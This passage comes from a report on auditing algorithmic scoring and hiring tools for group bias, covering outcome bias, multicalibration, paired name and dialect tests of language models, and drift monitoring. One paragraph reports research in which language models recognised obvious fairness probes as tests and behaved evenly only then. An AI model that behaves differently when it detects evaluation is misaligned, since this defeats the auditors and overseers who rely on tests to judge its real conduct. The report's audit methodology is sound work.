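*r*<sub>all</sub> = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is the correlation among those selected and *u* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by theirs. A correlation of 0.3 among hires becomes 0.53 if the applicants' scores were twice as spread out. Marini and colleagues applied a more elaborate correction to their SAT correlations. Their residuals still describe only students who enrolled.

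No such formula can account for what a recruiter saw but did not record. Suppose recruiters accept a low-scoring applicant only after an impressive interview, and demand a better interview from women than from men. The women they hire will outperform the men they hire with the same score, so the test will seem biased against women even though the interviewers caused the difference.

The direction of a finding can depend on how researchers handle range restriction. As Aguinis and Culpepper recount, Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that cognitive tests often underpredict Hispanic applicants' job performance. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and Berry used 119 studies to argue that the tests overpredict it. A central dispute was whether to correct the gap in test scores for range restriction. Most of the 119 studies had tested existing employees, and few recorded how the employer had chosen them.

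The most convincing remedy is to accept some low scorers at random and see how they do. To check a predicted success rate of 20% to within 8 percentage points, an employer would have to hire about 96 people from the group, and about 77 of them would fail if the prediction was right. That many failures may be tolerable for a short trial shift or an optional course, but hardly for a permanent job. Outcomes recorded elsewhere, such as later employment with any company, also cover rejected applicants. An auditor who has neither random acceptances nor outside records can fall back on human ratings of the work itself.

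### When the outcome is biased

Outcome data can mislead even when everyone has a recorded outcome. COMPAS's critics and defenders both relied on recorded reoffending, but the police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to get caught, the records overstate that group's reoffending relative to the other's, and a model that matches the records will look calibrated despite repeating the error.

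In employment, the usual outcome is a manager's rating. Suppose managers rate one group 0.2 points too low. An unbiased test will then appear to overpredict that group's performance by 0.2 points, and an auditor may conclude that it favours them. A test that shares the managers' prejudice will pass the same check. The hiring games trained on managers' favourite employees are especially prone to this problem if the same managers later rate the new hires.

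Counting garments avoids relying on a manager's opinion, but output still depends on a worker's machine and shift. College grades have a similar weakness because students choose courses that differ in difficulty. Course choice might explain part of the gap between women and men in the SAT study. An auditor should therefore check more than one outcome, preferably with different weaknesses, such as supervisors' ratings and measured output.

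### The health algorithm that predicted cost

An outcome can also be recorded accurately but be the wrong one for a model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to find patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with complex medical needs, but the software, which did not use race, predicted each patient's costs for the following year.

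The researchers had scores, bills and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The software's scores were well calibrated for cost but not for health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they faced barriers to getting care and received worse treatment when they sought it. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate their health needs.

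To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This was an ideal correction, made with knowledge of each patient's actual illnesses. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 26.7% of the top-scoring group if the model predicted chronic conditions and 14.1% if it predicted cost, both still well below 46.5%.

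Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score, their share would have been 26.9%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, conclude that audits should identify who chose a system's objective and which alternatives they considered. Their argument is sound, because no calibration check against cost could have revealed the fault; finding it required a second outcome. Where several outcomes are on record, software may help choose among them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that compared three candidate outcomes in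 the same health data with only 1,024 patients. But software can't select an outcome that nobody measured. An employer that records only how long people stay in a job can't tell from its data whether they did the job well.

### Multicalibration

**Multicalibration** requires calibration in every group on a list, including overlapping ones such as women, Black applicants and Black women. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures a group's error as the average squared gap between score and success rate. In this report's notation, that is

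Σ<sub>v</sub> P(*M* = *v* | *G* = *g*) × [*v* − P(*Y* = 1 | *M* = *v*, *G* = *g*)]²,

where *Y* = 1 means success. A model is approximately multicalibrated if this number is small for every group *g*.

In the usual procedure, a developer finds the combination of group and score with the largest error, sets those people's scores to their observed success rate, and searches again. The search has to be repeated because a correction for women also changes the scores of Black women. Each correction reduces the average squared error across all people. If a combination contains 1% of people and their score is off by 10 percentage points, fixing it reduces that average by 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001.

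The procedure is difficult because it needs a lot of data. Dividing each of the 40 intersecting groups in the earlier example into ten bins gives 400 success rates to estimate. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 people, so the auditor needs 154,000 people with known outcomes if they are spread evenly across the bins, and many more in practice. With fewer, the procedure will start adjusting scores in response to chance variation. The developer should therefore test the corrected scores on people whose outcomes were not used to make the corrections.

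Multicalibration also does not resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The model in the hiring example is calibrated for both groups, yet it selects 80% of capable people in one and 50% in the other.

### The confidence of language models

A general language model can report its confidence in a mark, and a testing programme might use this to decide which essays a person should check. Suppose that when the model reports 90% confidence, it marks 75% of English learners' essays correctly and 90% of other pupils' essays. If nobody checks these essays, English learners would get a wrong mark two and a half times as often as other pupils.

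Recent research gives reasons to check calibration separately for each group. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight families of models in more than 100 languages and found systematically worse calibration outside English. For nearly all the other languages, confidence estimates from the model's later middle layers were more reliable than those from its final layer, and using them closed part of the gap. Users of commercial models usually can't see those layers. The finding suggests a risk for English learners but doesn't measure it, because their essays are in English. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that disparities in confidence by race, gender and age could perpetuate inequities in education. A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one group, so general tests of commercial models, such as those in *Confidence Calibration in Large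 Language Models* (2026), can't replace a check by group.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that evaluate other text. The method detects patterns of error from the model's internal representation of each case, so it can correct errors for some groups that nobody has labelled. Its guarantee covers only groups whose errors can be detected from that representation, and supplying known group labels can reduce the remaining error. A testing programme would still need to know which pupils are English learners to confirm that the correction had worked for them.

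## Auditing without access to the model

Checking predictions against outcomes requires records that usually only a vendor or employer holds. A school district choosing an essay engine, or a journalist investigating a hiring tool, often has only the vendor's published claims and perhaps a way to submit inputs and read the scores. An outsider with this limited access can answer some fairness questions well but cannot answer others.

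### Levels of access

| What the auditor has | Questions it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published claims | Which groups and measures the vendor says it checked | Whether the results are right, or apply to this buyer |
| Queries (submitting inputs and reading scores) | Whether a name, dialect or other signal changes the score | How real applicants fare, and what causes a gap |
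| Decision records with group labels | Selection rates; with ratings or outcomes added, separation and calibration too | What causes a gap |
| Features and training data | Whether biased labels or stand-ins for group membership went into the model | How the finished model uses them |
| Weights and code | How the system calculates a score and which features affect it | Whether it measures the right thing |

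Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, had only the first level of access. They studied three hiring tools used in Britain, pymetrics, HireVue and Applied, through white papers, patents and marketing material. From these they could establish that pymetrics and HireVue tested for bias by American standards, although British law is different, but they could not check any results. The pymetrics patent reported no significant differences in final scores by age, gender or race, which is weak evidence of equality unless the sample was large.

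Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Developers can produce many different models from the same training data and method, so only tests of the finished model show how it behaves. With query access and no other help from the vendor, a district could submit several hundred essays that its own staff have double-rated, compare machine scores with human ratings for each group, and correct for rater error. It would need permission to share the pupils' work. Few employers have the comparable ratings of applicants needed to audit a hiring system this way.

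Only decision records show what happened to real people. An auditor who has all the code but no data on applicants cannot calculate a selection rate. Bommasani and colleagues needed records to find the gaps in individual positions that pooled figures had hidden. Under New York's hiring law, as Cen and Alur explain, auditors may use test inputs only when there is too little historical data, and they may not infer anyone's race or sex. If a tool's users rarely record race or sex, test inputs may be the only option.

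### Choosing the signal and keeping quality equal

In a **paired test**, the auditor submits two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership and compares the scores. Kline and colleagues ran a similar study of employers, but software is cheaper to test and can score both versions of the same CV without raising suspicion.

The auditor should use a signal that the system would receive in practice. A name suits a tool that reads CVs, but not an essay engine that never receives names. For essays, the auditor might use dialect features or errors typical of people with a particular first language. A direct statement, such as "this pupil is an English learner", is the clearest signal, but it is realistic only if teachers would include it in the prompt.

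Real CVs contain several signals at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) therefore made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They varied the name, title, pronouns and affiliations, and described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". Using several signals is more realistic, but makes it harder to tell which one had an effect.

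An auditor should also check that the model picks up the signal of group membership. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidate's group, they identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified only 48% of Native American versions and 8% of White ones, and for most of the rest they answered that they could not tell. A test that finds no effect for Native American applicants would therefore be hard to interpret.

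Keeping quality equal is easy with names, since the auditor can put two names on the same CV. If different names end up on different CVs, the auditor has to make sure the CVs are equally good. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found an apparent gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants when they reworded their instructions to five language models, but the Black names in that part of the study were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

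Dialect and second-language features are much harder to test, because rewriting an essay to change them can also make its argument less clear. The best safeguard is to have qualified raters score both versions under the scoring guide, with no rater seeing both. The auditor can then compare the change in machine score with the change in human ratings.

### Repeating the calls

Some systems give the same input different scores. *Humanless Resources?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group's staff opened trial accounts as employers. For each of two jobs, they posted ten identical adverts and applied to all ten with the same CV. The scores varied on both platforms.

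On Talenteria, the variation was large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers had set the platform to reject scores below 6 out of 10 and to send scores from 6 to 9 to interview. Both platforms also preferred CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advert, even though these left out the names of the candidate's employers and universities. Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is possible and that human reviewers may also judge the same CV differently. It added that it could not comment conclusively without the test data.

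The tests show that luck can decide an application. Suppose an applicant's scores average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 6. She has a 31% chance of rejection, and two identical applicants with her score distribution would get different decisions 43% of the time. Comparing group averages would not reveal this variation. The tests are not evidence of discrimination, however, because they used the CVs of only two people and compared no groups.

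For a paired test, the lesson is that a single pair proves nothing. The auditor should first submit identical inputs several times to see how much the scores vary. If she then tests *n* texts and submits each version *k* times, the standard error of the average effect is

√[(*ω*² + 2*σ*²/*k*) / *n*],

where *σ* is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one input and *ω* is how much the signal's true effect varies from text to text. Repeating calls reduces only the second term. With *ω* = 0.2 and *σ* = 0.3, 400 calls give a standard error of 0.036 if the auditor uses 100 texts and submits each version twice, but 0.033 if she uses 200 texts and submits each version once. Once she knows how noisy the system is, new texts are therefore usually worth more than further repeats.

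A language model's temperature controls its randomness. Setting it to zero reduces the noise but may not remove it. The auditor should also record the date and model version of every call, because a provider may change or restrict a model during a study, as happened in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026).

### Analysing the pairs

For numerical scores, the auditor averages the differences within pairs. This takes far less data than comparing separate groups because each text is compared with another version of itself. With the figures above and one call per version, about 170 pairs are enough to detect an effect of 0.1 points with 80% power, while the earlier example of two separate groups needed about 770 responses from each.

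For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with different decisions say anything about the gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious profiles, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, advanced only the White candidate in *b* = 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in *c* = 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether such an uneven split could be chance:

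χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Each job advert appeared in four pairs, so the researchers also resampled whole adverts to check their margins of error.

If the tool ranks several candidates at once, the auditor should rotate their order. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race.

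### Results for CVs

| | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Advance or reject; 14 models, 24,024 pairs each for race | GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points; the 13 newer models showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings, decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage; five models, 40,726 requests | None of 36 comparisons was significant after correction |
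| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimates; five models, 2,484 CVs in 12 versions | Estimates for men were 1.0% to 2.8% higher |

GPT-3.5's preference for White names was about as large as the gap Kline and colleagues found at big employers. Gao and colleagues describe the newer results as a reversal, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so the results show that newer models differ from GPT-3.5, not that they differ from older models in general. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

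Vohra and Ravikiran tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Across all five models, the gap between Black and White names in the share of applicants shortlisted was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excluded gaps much above 0.5 points in either direction. They also planted artificial gaps in their triage data to test their method. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. Any auditor who reports no effect should run a similar check.

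The salary results favour men, whereas the newer models preferred women, but Keita and colleagues asked for a different judgement and used more signals of gender. To separate the effects of these signals, they used the same descriptive words in the male and female versions of 300 CVs. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four instructed to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Most of the rest came from the descriptive words, which a real woman's CV might not contain.

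These studies suggest that when recent models make a simple decision about a short application, names have a small effect that does not consistently harm Black or female applicants. This may not hold for a complete hiring product. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Such a preference is still unequal treatment, even though employers have often rejected these groups. An employer therefore has to test its own prompt, model and type of decision.

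### Results for written answers

In early experiments, researchers gave the model a text along with details about its supposed writer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes one by Warr, in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical school writing different scores depending on the pupil's stated race, family income and type of school.

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* reports a larger test, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale. Adding the writer's background to the prompt raised scores by 2.2 points on average. The increase was significant for White, Hispanic and mixed-race pupils but not for Black or Asian pupils. The paper presents this as newer models inflating scores for marginalised groups, but White pupils gained about as much as Hispanic pupils. Also, an increase that is significant for one group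 but not another doesn't show that the effect differs between them, especially when some groups are small.

Scores were about the same with both a scoring guide and the background in the prompt as with neither. The background still affected scores when the guide was present. The guide alone lowered scores by 3.0 points, so adding the background to it must have raised them by about 3.5.

Changing the writing itself is a more realistic test for an essay engine. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, then told two open models to ignore style when grading. The table shows how many points out of 10 the 20 essays lost on average.

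| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Scores hardly changed in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to verify. The losses on essays were large for models instructed to ignore style. However, the researchers gave each question a single human score and did not have people score the rewritten versions, so some of the loss may reflect arguments that became less clear in the rewriting.

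The study also illustrates a problem with standardised effect sizes. Non-native phrasing lowered scores by more points with Llama than with Qwen, but the effect size was smaller for Llama (2.3) than for Qwen (2.9). For paired tests, researchers often divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, so a small but very consistent penalty can produce a very large effect size. An audit should also report the change in points.

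Walsh and Ivan got a much more reassuring result for their company's test of personal and professional skills, in which spelling is not supposed to count. They randomly altered 30% of the characters in each answer, which made the text barely legible, but the average score on a five-point scale fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. This may be because the system first identifies specific behaviours, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and then calculates a score from those. However, random typing errors are not much like the typical errors of second-language writers, such as a wrong preposition or a missing article, so the result does not show that the system treats these writers fairly.

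### When a model can tell who wrote an essay

A text can reveal its writer's demographic identity even without a name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which nine open models detected demographic identity from the prose of CVs without names.

The 2025 study *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* examined whether guesses of this kind are associated with unfair scoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by American pupils on six topics. In separate sessions, the model guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay. It guessed gender for only about 8% of essays but native-speaker status for almost all of them, and these guesses were right 82% of the time on average.

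That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. On five of the six topics, someone who always answered "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o. The exception was distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and the model was right 86% of the time.

Scoring bias was larger when the guess was correct. For essays with a correct guess, first language explained 9.3% of the variation in scoring errors among pupils with the same human rating, and 5.5% of the variation in average error. Neither figure was significant when the guess was wrong or the model was uncertain, but there were far fewer of these essays.

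Some of the extra bias among essays whose writers GPT-4o classified correctly could be an artefact, so it is not clear evidence that the model identified non-native writers and then marked them differently. Sorting essays by whether the guess was correct changes which essays are compared. The correctly classified native speakers are those whose writing looks native, and the correctly classified non-native speakers are those with obvious second-language features, so the two groups probably differ more in writing quality than native and non-native writers do in general. That larger difference would enlarge the false gap that comes from matching pupils on noisy human ratings.

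A paired test would give a clearer answer. An auditor could have the system score the same essays with the writer's first language stated correctly, stated incorrectly and left out. She could also correct the features that reveal the writer's first language and see whether the automated score rises more than human ratings do.

### What paired tests miss

Keita and colleagues note that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that marks down a distinctively Black name may partly be responding to assumptions about class. Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from determining the result, but does not separate race from class. The applicant is harmed either way, but knowing the cause would help a developer fix the problem.

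A model may also recognize artificial inputs as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests they had received to rank candidates and asked what the requests were for. When the candidates were identical except for one detail, the models described 89% of the requests as fairness or bias tests. They had also ranked all such candidates as equal, whether the detail was race or a hobby. When the researchers mixed the names among applications of different quality, the models described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. Auditors should therefore disguise the comparison in this way, or they may learn only how the model behaves in obvious tests.

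A finding of no effect applies only to the signals and type of question tested, so a model that ignores names may still respond to dialect. Vohra and Ravikiran tested only names, with just 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and they warn against treating their result as a certificate of fairness.

Paired tests are weakest where groups write differently. An engine that never receives names will pass any name test, but may still deduct too much for wrong prepositions. A paired test of preposition errors could measure the excess deduction, say 0.02 points per error. The auditor would also need real essays to find out how often each group makes the error. If English learners make six such errors per essay and other pupils make one, the excess deduction lowers English learners' scores by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points more than other pupils' scores, on average.

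### What internal access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider two kinds of access beyond queries. Auditors may have access to the model's inner workings, such as its weights, or to information about how the company built and uses the model, including code, training data and internal evaluations. They conclude that both kinds allow much closer scrutiny than queries alone. This is compatible with the view of Cen and Alur, who regard queries as a minimum and acknowledge that they reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices.

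Access to an engine's training labels, features and documents helps most in finding causes. If the engine gives a dialect lower scores, an auditor with the training labels can have new raters score some of the same essays to check whether the original raters were already too harsh. With the features, she can look for those that differ between groups among equally good essays, as Johnson and McCaffrey did when they traced an advantage to words copied from the question. Documents can reveal even more. A description of the health algorithm's target would have shown its main fault, which was that it predicted cost instead of illness.

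A model can contain information about a writer's group, as Kwako and Ormerod's did, without using it in the score. Suppose a model's last layer calculates

score = **w** · **h** + *c*,

where **h** is the list of numbers that represents the essay, **w** is a list of weights, *c* is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose also that moving **h** in a direction **d** makes the essay look more like an English learner's. A move of size *δ* changes the score by *δ*(**w** · **d**). If **w** · **d** is zero, the last layer ignores that information. If it is negative, the engine gives lower scores to essays with those features, but some of the penalty may be for grammar errors that the scoring guide says should count. Human ratings are still necessary to decide how much of it is fair.

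### Who arranges the access

In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University examined pymetrics from the inside. The company gave them source code, internal manuals and the code files for seven completed client projects, along with the data for one of those projects (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). Six of the files were fairly standard, and the seventh came from a client that had asked for extensive changes.

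The researchers confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. They tried and failed to get a biased model through the checks by supplying manipulated data about a client's employees. The software did not prevent staff from releasing an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

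Pymetrics paid for the audit, but the contract limited its influence. The university received the full payment as a grant before the researchers delivered their findings. The company did not know in advance which tests they would run. The researchers could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. They also posted the contract and a lightly redacted report on a page called *Algorithm Audits*.

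The audit's scope was a more serious limitation than the payment. The researchers agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how the models had performed since their release. They also could not establish whether the company's test sample resembled real applicants. The audit showed that pymetrics carried out its own fairness check properly, but not that the check was adequate. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

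Under a different arrangement with pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues received decision records and chose their own questions, and the company had no veto. This arrangement suits questions about how real applicants fare, including questions the vendor would not have asked. But it depends on a company volunteering its data. The researchers' access ended in December 2025, which makes their analysis harder to check or extend.

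A regulator may be able to audit a company without its consent. Cen and Alur note that European data-protection authorities have broad powers to test whether companies comply with the law, although their demands must be necessary and proportionate. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has reviewed AI recruitment tools, but its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* deals with privacy risks and possible breaches of data-protection law, which overlap only partly with fair scoring. In the ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?*, employers said they tend to use automated tools early, before direct human contact. Applicants rejected at that stage are the least likely to find out why, so they have the most to gain from a regulator that can demand records.

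Regardless of who pays for an audit, its findings depend heavily on who picks the models for inspection. If a tenth of a vendor's models had a serious gap, a random sample of six would contain none of them about half the time, and a vendor choosing its own sample could leave them all out. Vendors can also commission several audits and publish only the best, unless they have to announce each one in advance. Even a legal duty to publish can fail. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that New York's law has had limited effect because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concludes from the incentives involved that audits will not produce accountability without standards and regulatory oversight.

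Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. Published code could help competitors, applicants' data are private, and a test-taker who knew the exact features could inflate her score without writing any better. None of these reasons justifies hiding the results. The Northeastern team worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, so the company kept control of its code and data but not of the findings. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask for similar terms, permission to run its own paired tests and a copy of its own decision records.

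## Monitoring scores after launch

A passed audit is evidence about the responses and software tested, and both can change. Pymetrics checked its hiring models for group gaps before launch, yet Bommasani and colleagues found gaps in some positions once real people applied. *Drift* is a change over time in how scores relate to the quality they are meant to measure. An auditor who wants to detect drift for each group has to plan before launch, because she will need a baseline.

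### What can change

Average scores can change without any drift in the scoring if different people take the test. In December 2023, when software first did most of the marking on STAAR, about 8 in 10 written answers on the English II exam got zero points. The previous spring, when people marked everything, about a quarter did. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, saw this as a reason to doubt the engine. The state replied that many pupils who sit the exam in the autumn have already failed it once. The test-takers and the scorer changed at the same time, so the two percentages aren't enough to tell which change caused the rise. Having people rate a random sample of the December answers could show which one did.

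People may also start to write differently. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she thinks she once had AI score a practice essay so that pupils would get feedback from the kind of evaluator they would face. If pupils learn to write for the engine, their sentences may become more varied without their ideas improving, and machine scores will rise faster than human ratings. The risk is greater with job applications, because people write them at home with whatever AI tools they have. If an engine uses correct grammar as a measure of clear thinking, applicants who have a chatbot fix their grammar will score higher than they should, and a group with less access to chatbots will fall behind equally skilled applicants.

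Human raters' standards drift when experienced staff leave or a new supervisor reads the scoring guide more strictly. If raters become harsher and the engine stays the same, the engine will seem to have become more generous. The engine itself changes when a developer refits its model. A programme that rents a language model over the internet has less control over such changes, because the provider can replace or withdraw a version.

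### Why overall averages miss a group

Suppose the machine starts scoring a group that makes up 5% of test-takers 0.3 points lower. The overall mean falls by only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 points. If the difference between machine score and human rating has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as in earlier examples, an auditor would need about 17,000 human-rated responses for an 80% chance of detecting that change. To detect the drop in the group's own mean, she would need only 43 responses from the group, which a random sample of about 860 would include on average.

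### Anchors, live samples and control charts

Monitoring by group combines two sources of evidence. One is an *anchor set*, a fixed set of responses with trusted human ratings. The other is a sample of live responses. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before launch, collect anchors from every group and score level, leaving out any response that developers used to build the system. Store the machine's score for each.
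2. Rescore the anchors on a schedule, and after any change to the model, prompt or settings. Compare the new scores with the stored ones, group by group.
3. Send a random share of live responses to human raters who can't see the machine score, with a larger share from small groups.
4. Mix some anchors into the raters' work without telling them which they are.
5. Every week, calculate each group's average difference between machine score and human rating, and plot it.

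Extra sampling matters for small groups. If 2,000 people take a test each week and 100 belong to a small group, a random 5% sample for human rating includes about five people from that group. Rating half of the group's responses gives 50.

Anchors also become outdated. Essays from 2023 can't show how an engine scores a style of writing that pupils picked up later from AI tools. A programme should add new anchors every year and keep enough old ones to link scores across years.

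The weekly plot is a **control chart**. It has a line at the baseline and an alarm limit on either side:

baseline ± 3 × *σ*/√*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of responses from the group that week. With *σ* = 0.7 and *n* = 50, the limits are 0.30 points from the baseline. Three standard errors may seem lax beside the usual 1.96, but an auditor who follows ten groups for a year makes 520 comparisons. At 1.96 she would get about 26 false alarms, and at 3 she would get one or two.

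Wide limits delay real alarms. If the group's scores fell by 0.3 points, the chart would take two weeks on average to detect it. For a fall of 0.1 points it would take about ten months. A *cumulative sum* chart finds small, persistent changes sooner. The auditor converts each week's departure from the baseline into standard errors, *z*, and keeps a running total:

*C*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>old</sub> + *z* − 0.5).

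A second total tracks departures in the other direction, and the chart raises an alarm when either total reaches 5. This chart would detect the 0.1-point fall in about ten weeks on average, with slightly fewer false alarms than the ordinary chart.

As in equivalence testing, the programme should also decide the smallest change worth acting on. Another chart should track the gap between each group's difference and everyone else's. If every group's difference shifts by the same amount, there is a problem with the scores, but these gaps have not changed.

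### Telling machine drift from rater drift

An alarm on live responses shows that machine scores and human ratings have moved apart, but it doesn't show which of them changed. The anchors can usually be used to find out.

| What changed | Machine scores on anchors | New human ratings of anchors | Machine minus human on live responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Same | Same | Same at each true score, though the average may move |
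| How people write | Same | Same | Changes |
| The human raters | Same | Change | Changes |
| The model | Change | Same | Changes |

Suppose machine scores for English learners used to match human ratings on average but are now 0.15 points lower. If the engine now scores English learners' anchor responses 0.15 points lower than before, the engine has changed. If it scores them the same but raters score them 0.15 points higher, the raters have changed. If neither has changed, the cause lies in the live responses. Pupils may be writing differently, or the group may now include more strong writers, and an engine that pulls scores towards the middle of the scale will score them too low.

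The programme should have people score the affected group's responses until the cause of the alarm is known. It can then use the chart to estimate when the problem began and rescore every response since then, not just the cases that someone complained about. The Texas agency told The Austin Chronicle that if its engine does not match human scoring well enough, staff pause scoring, reprogram the engine and rescore all affected responses. That is a sound response if the engine has drifted. But if the raters have drifted, refitting the engine to their latest ratings copies their drift into the machine scores, which stops the alarm without fixing the problem.

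### Version changes in hosted language models

Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) is the most detailed test of what happens when a provider updates a model. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any scores, although no outside body recorded the date. The study used 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a 1,000-point scale, and the rest were in English. Twelve language models from four providers scored each essay three times, except that one model became unavailable before it could score the English essays.

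On the Brazilian essays, the models' correlations with human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. On average, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Correlation can't detect this difference, because it stays the same if a grader takes 100 points off every essay. On the English essays, two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the score range on average, while the models differed by 15% to 33%.

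All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Old version → new version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next, its results would fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if its pupils wrote just as well. The direction isn't predictable either, since one Sonnet update raised scores and the next lowered them. Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Sunkavalli reworded the English scoring guide, the order of the models from harshest to most generous changed considerably.

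When both versions scored the same anchor set of 20 essays, a paired test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Tracking QWK also detects shifts, but it is less sensitive and does not show whether the new version scores higher or lower. Sunkavalli added these monitoring tests after fixing the original plan, so their results are more tentative than the finding that the versions differ.

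Anchors can also correct a grader's average. Adding a constant, estimated from 100 human-rated essays, to each model's scores reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Estimating it from only ten essays reduced the error to 167. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which a constant can't fix, and some error in the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

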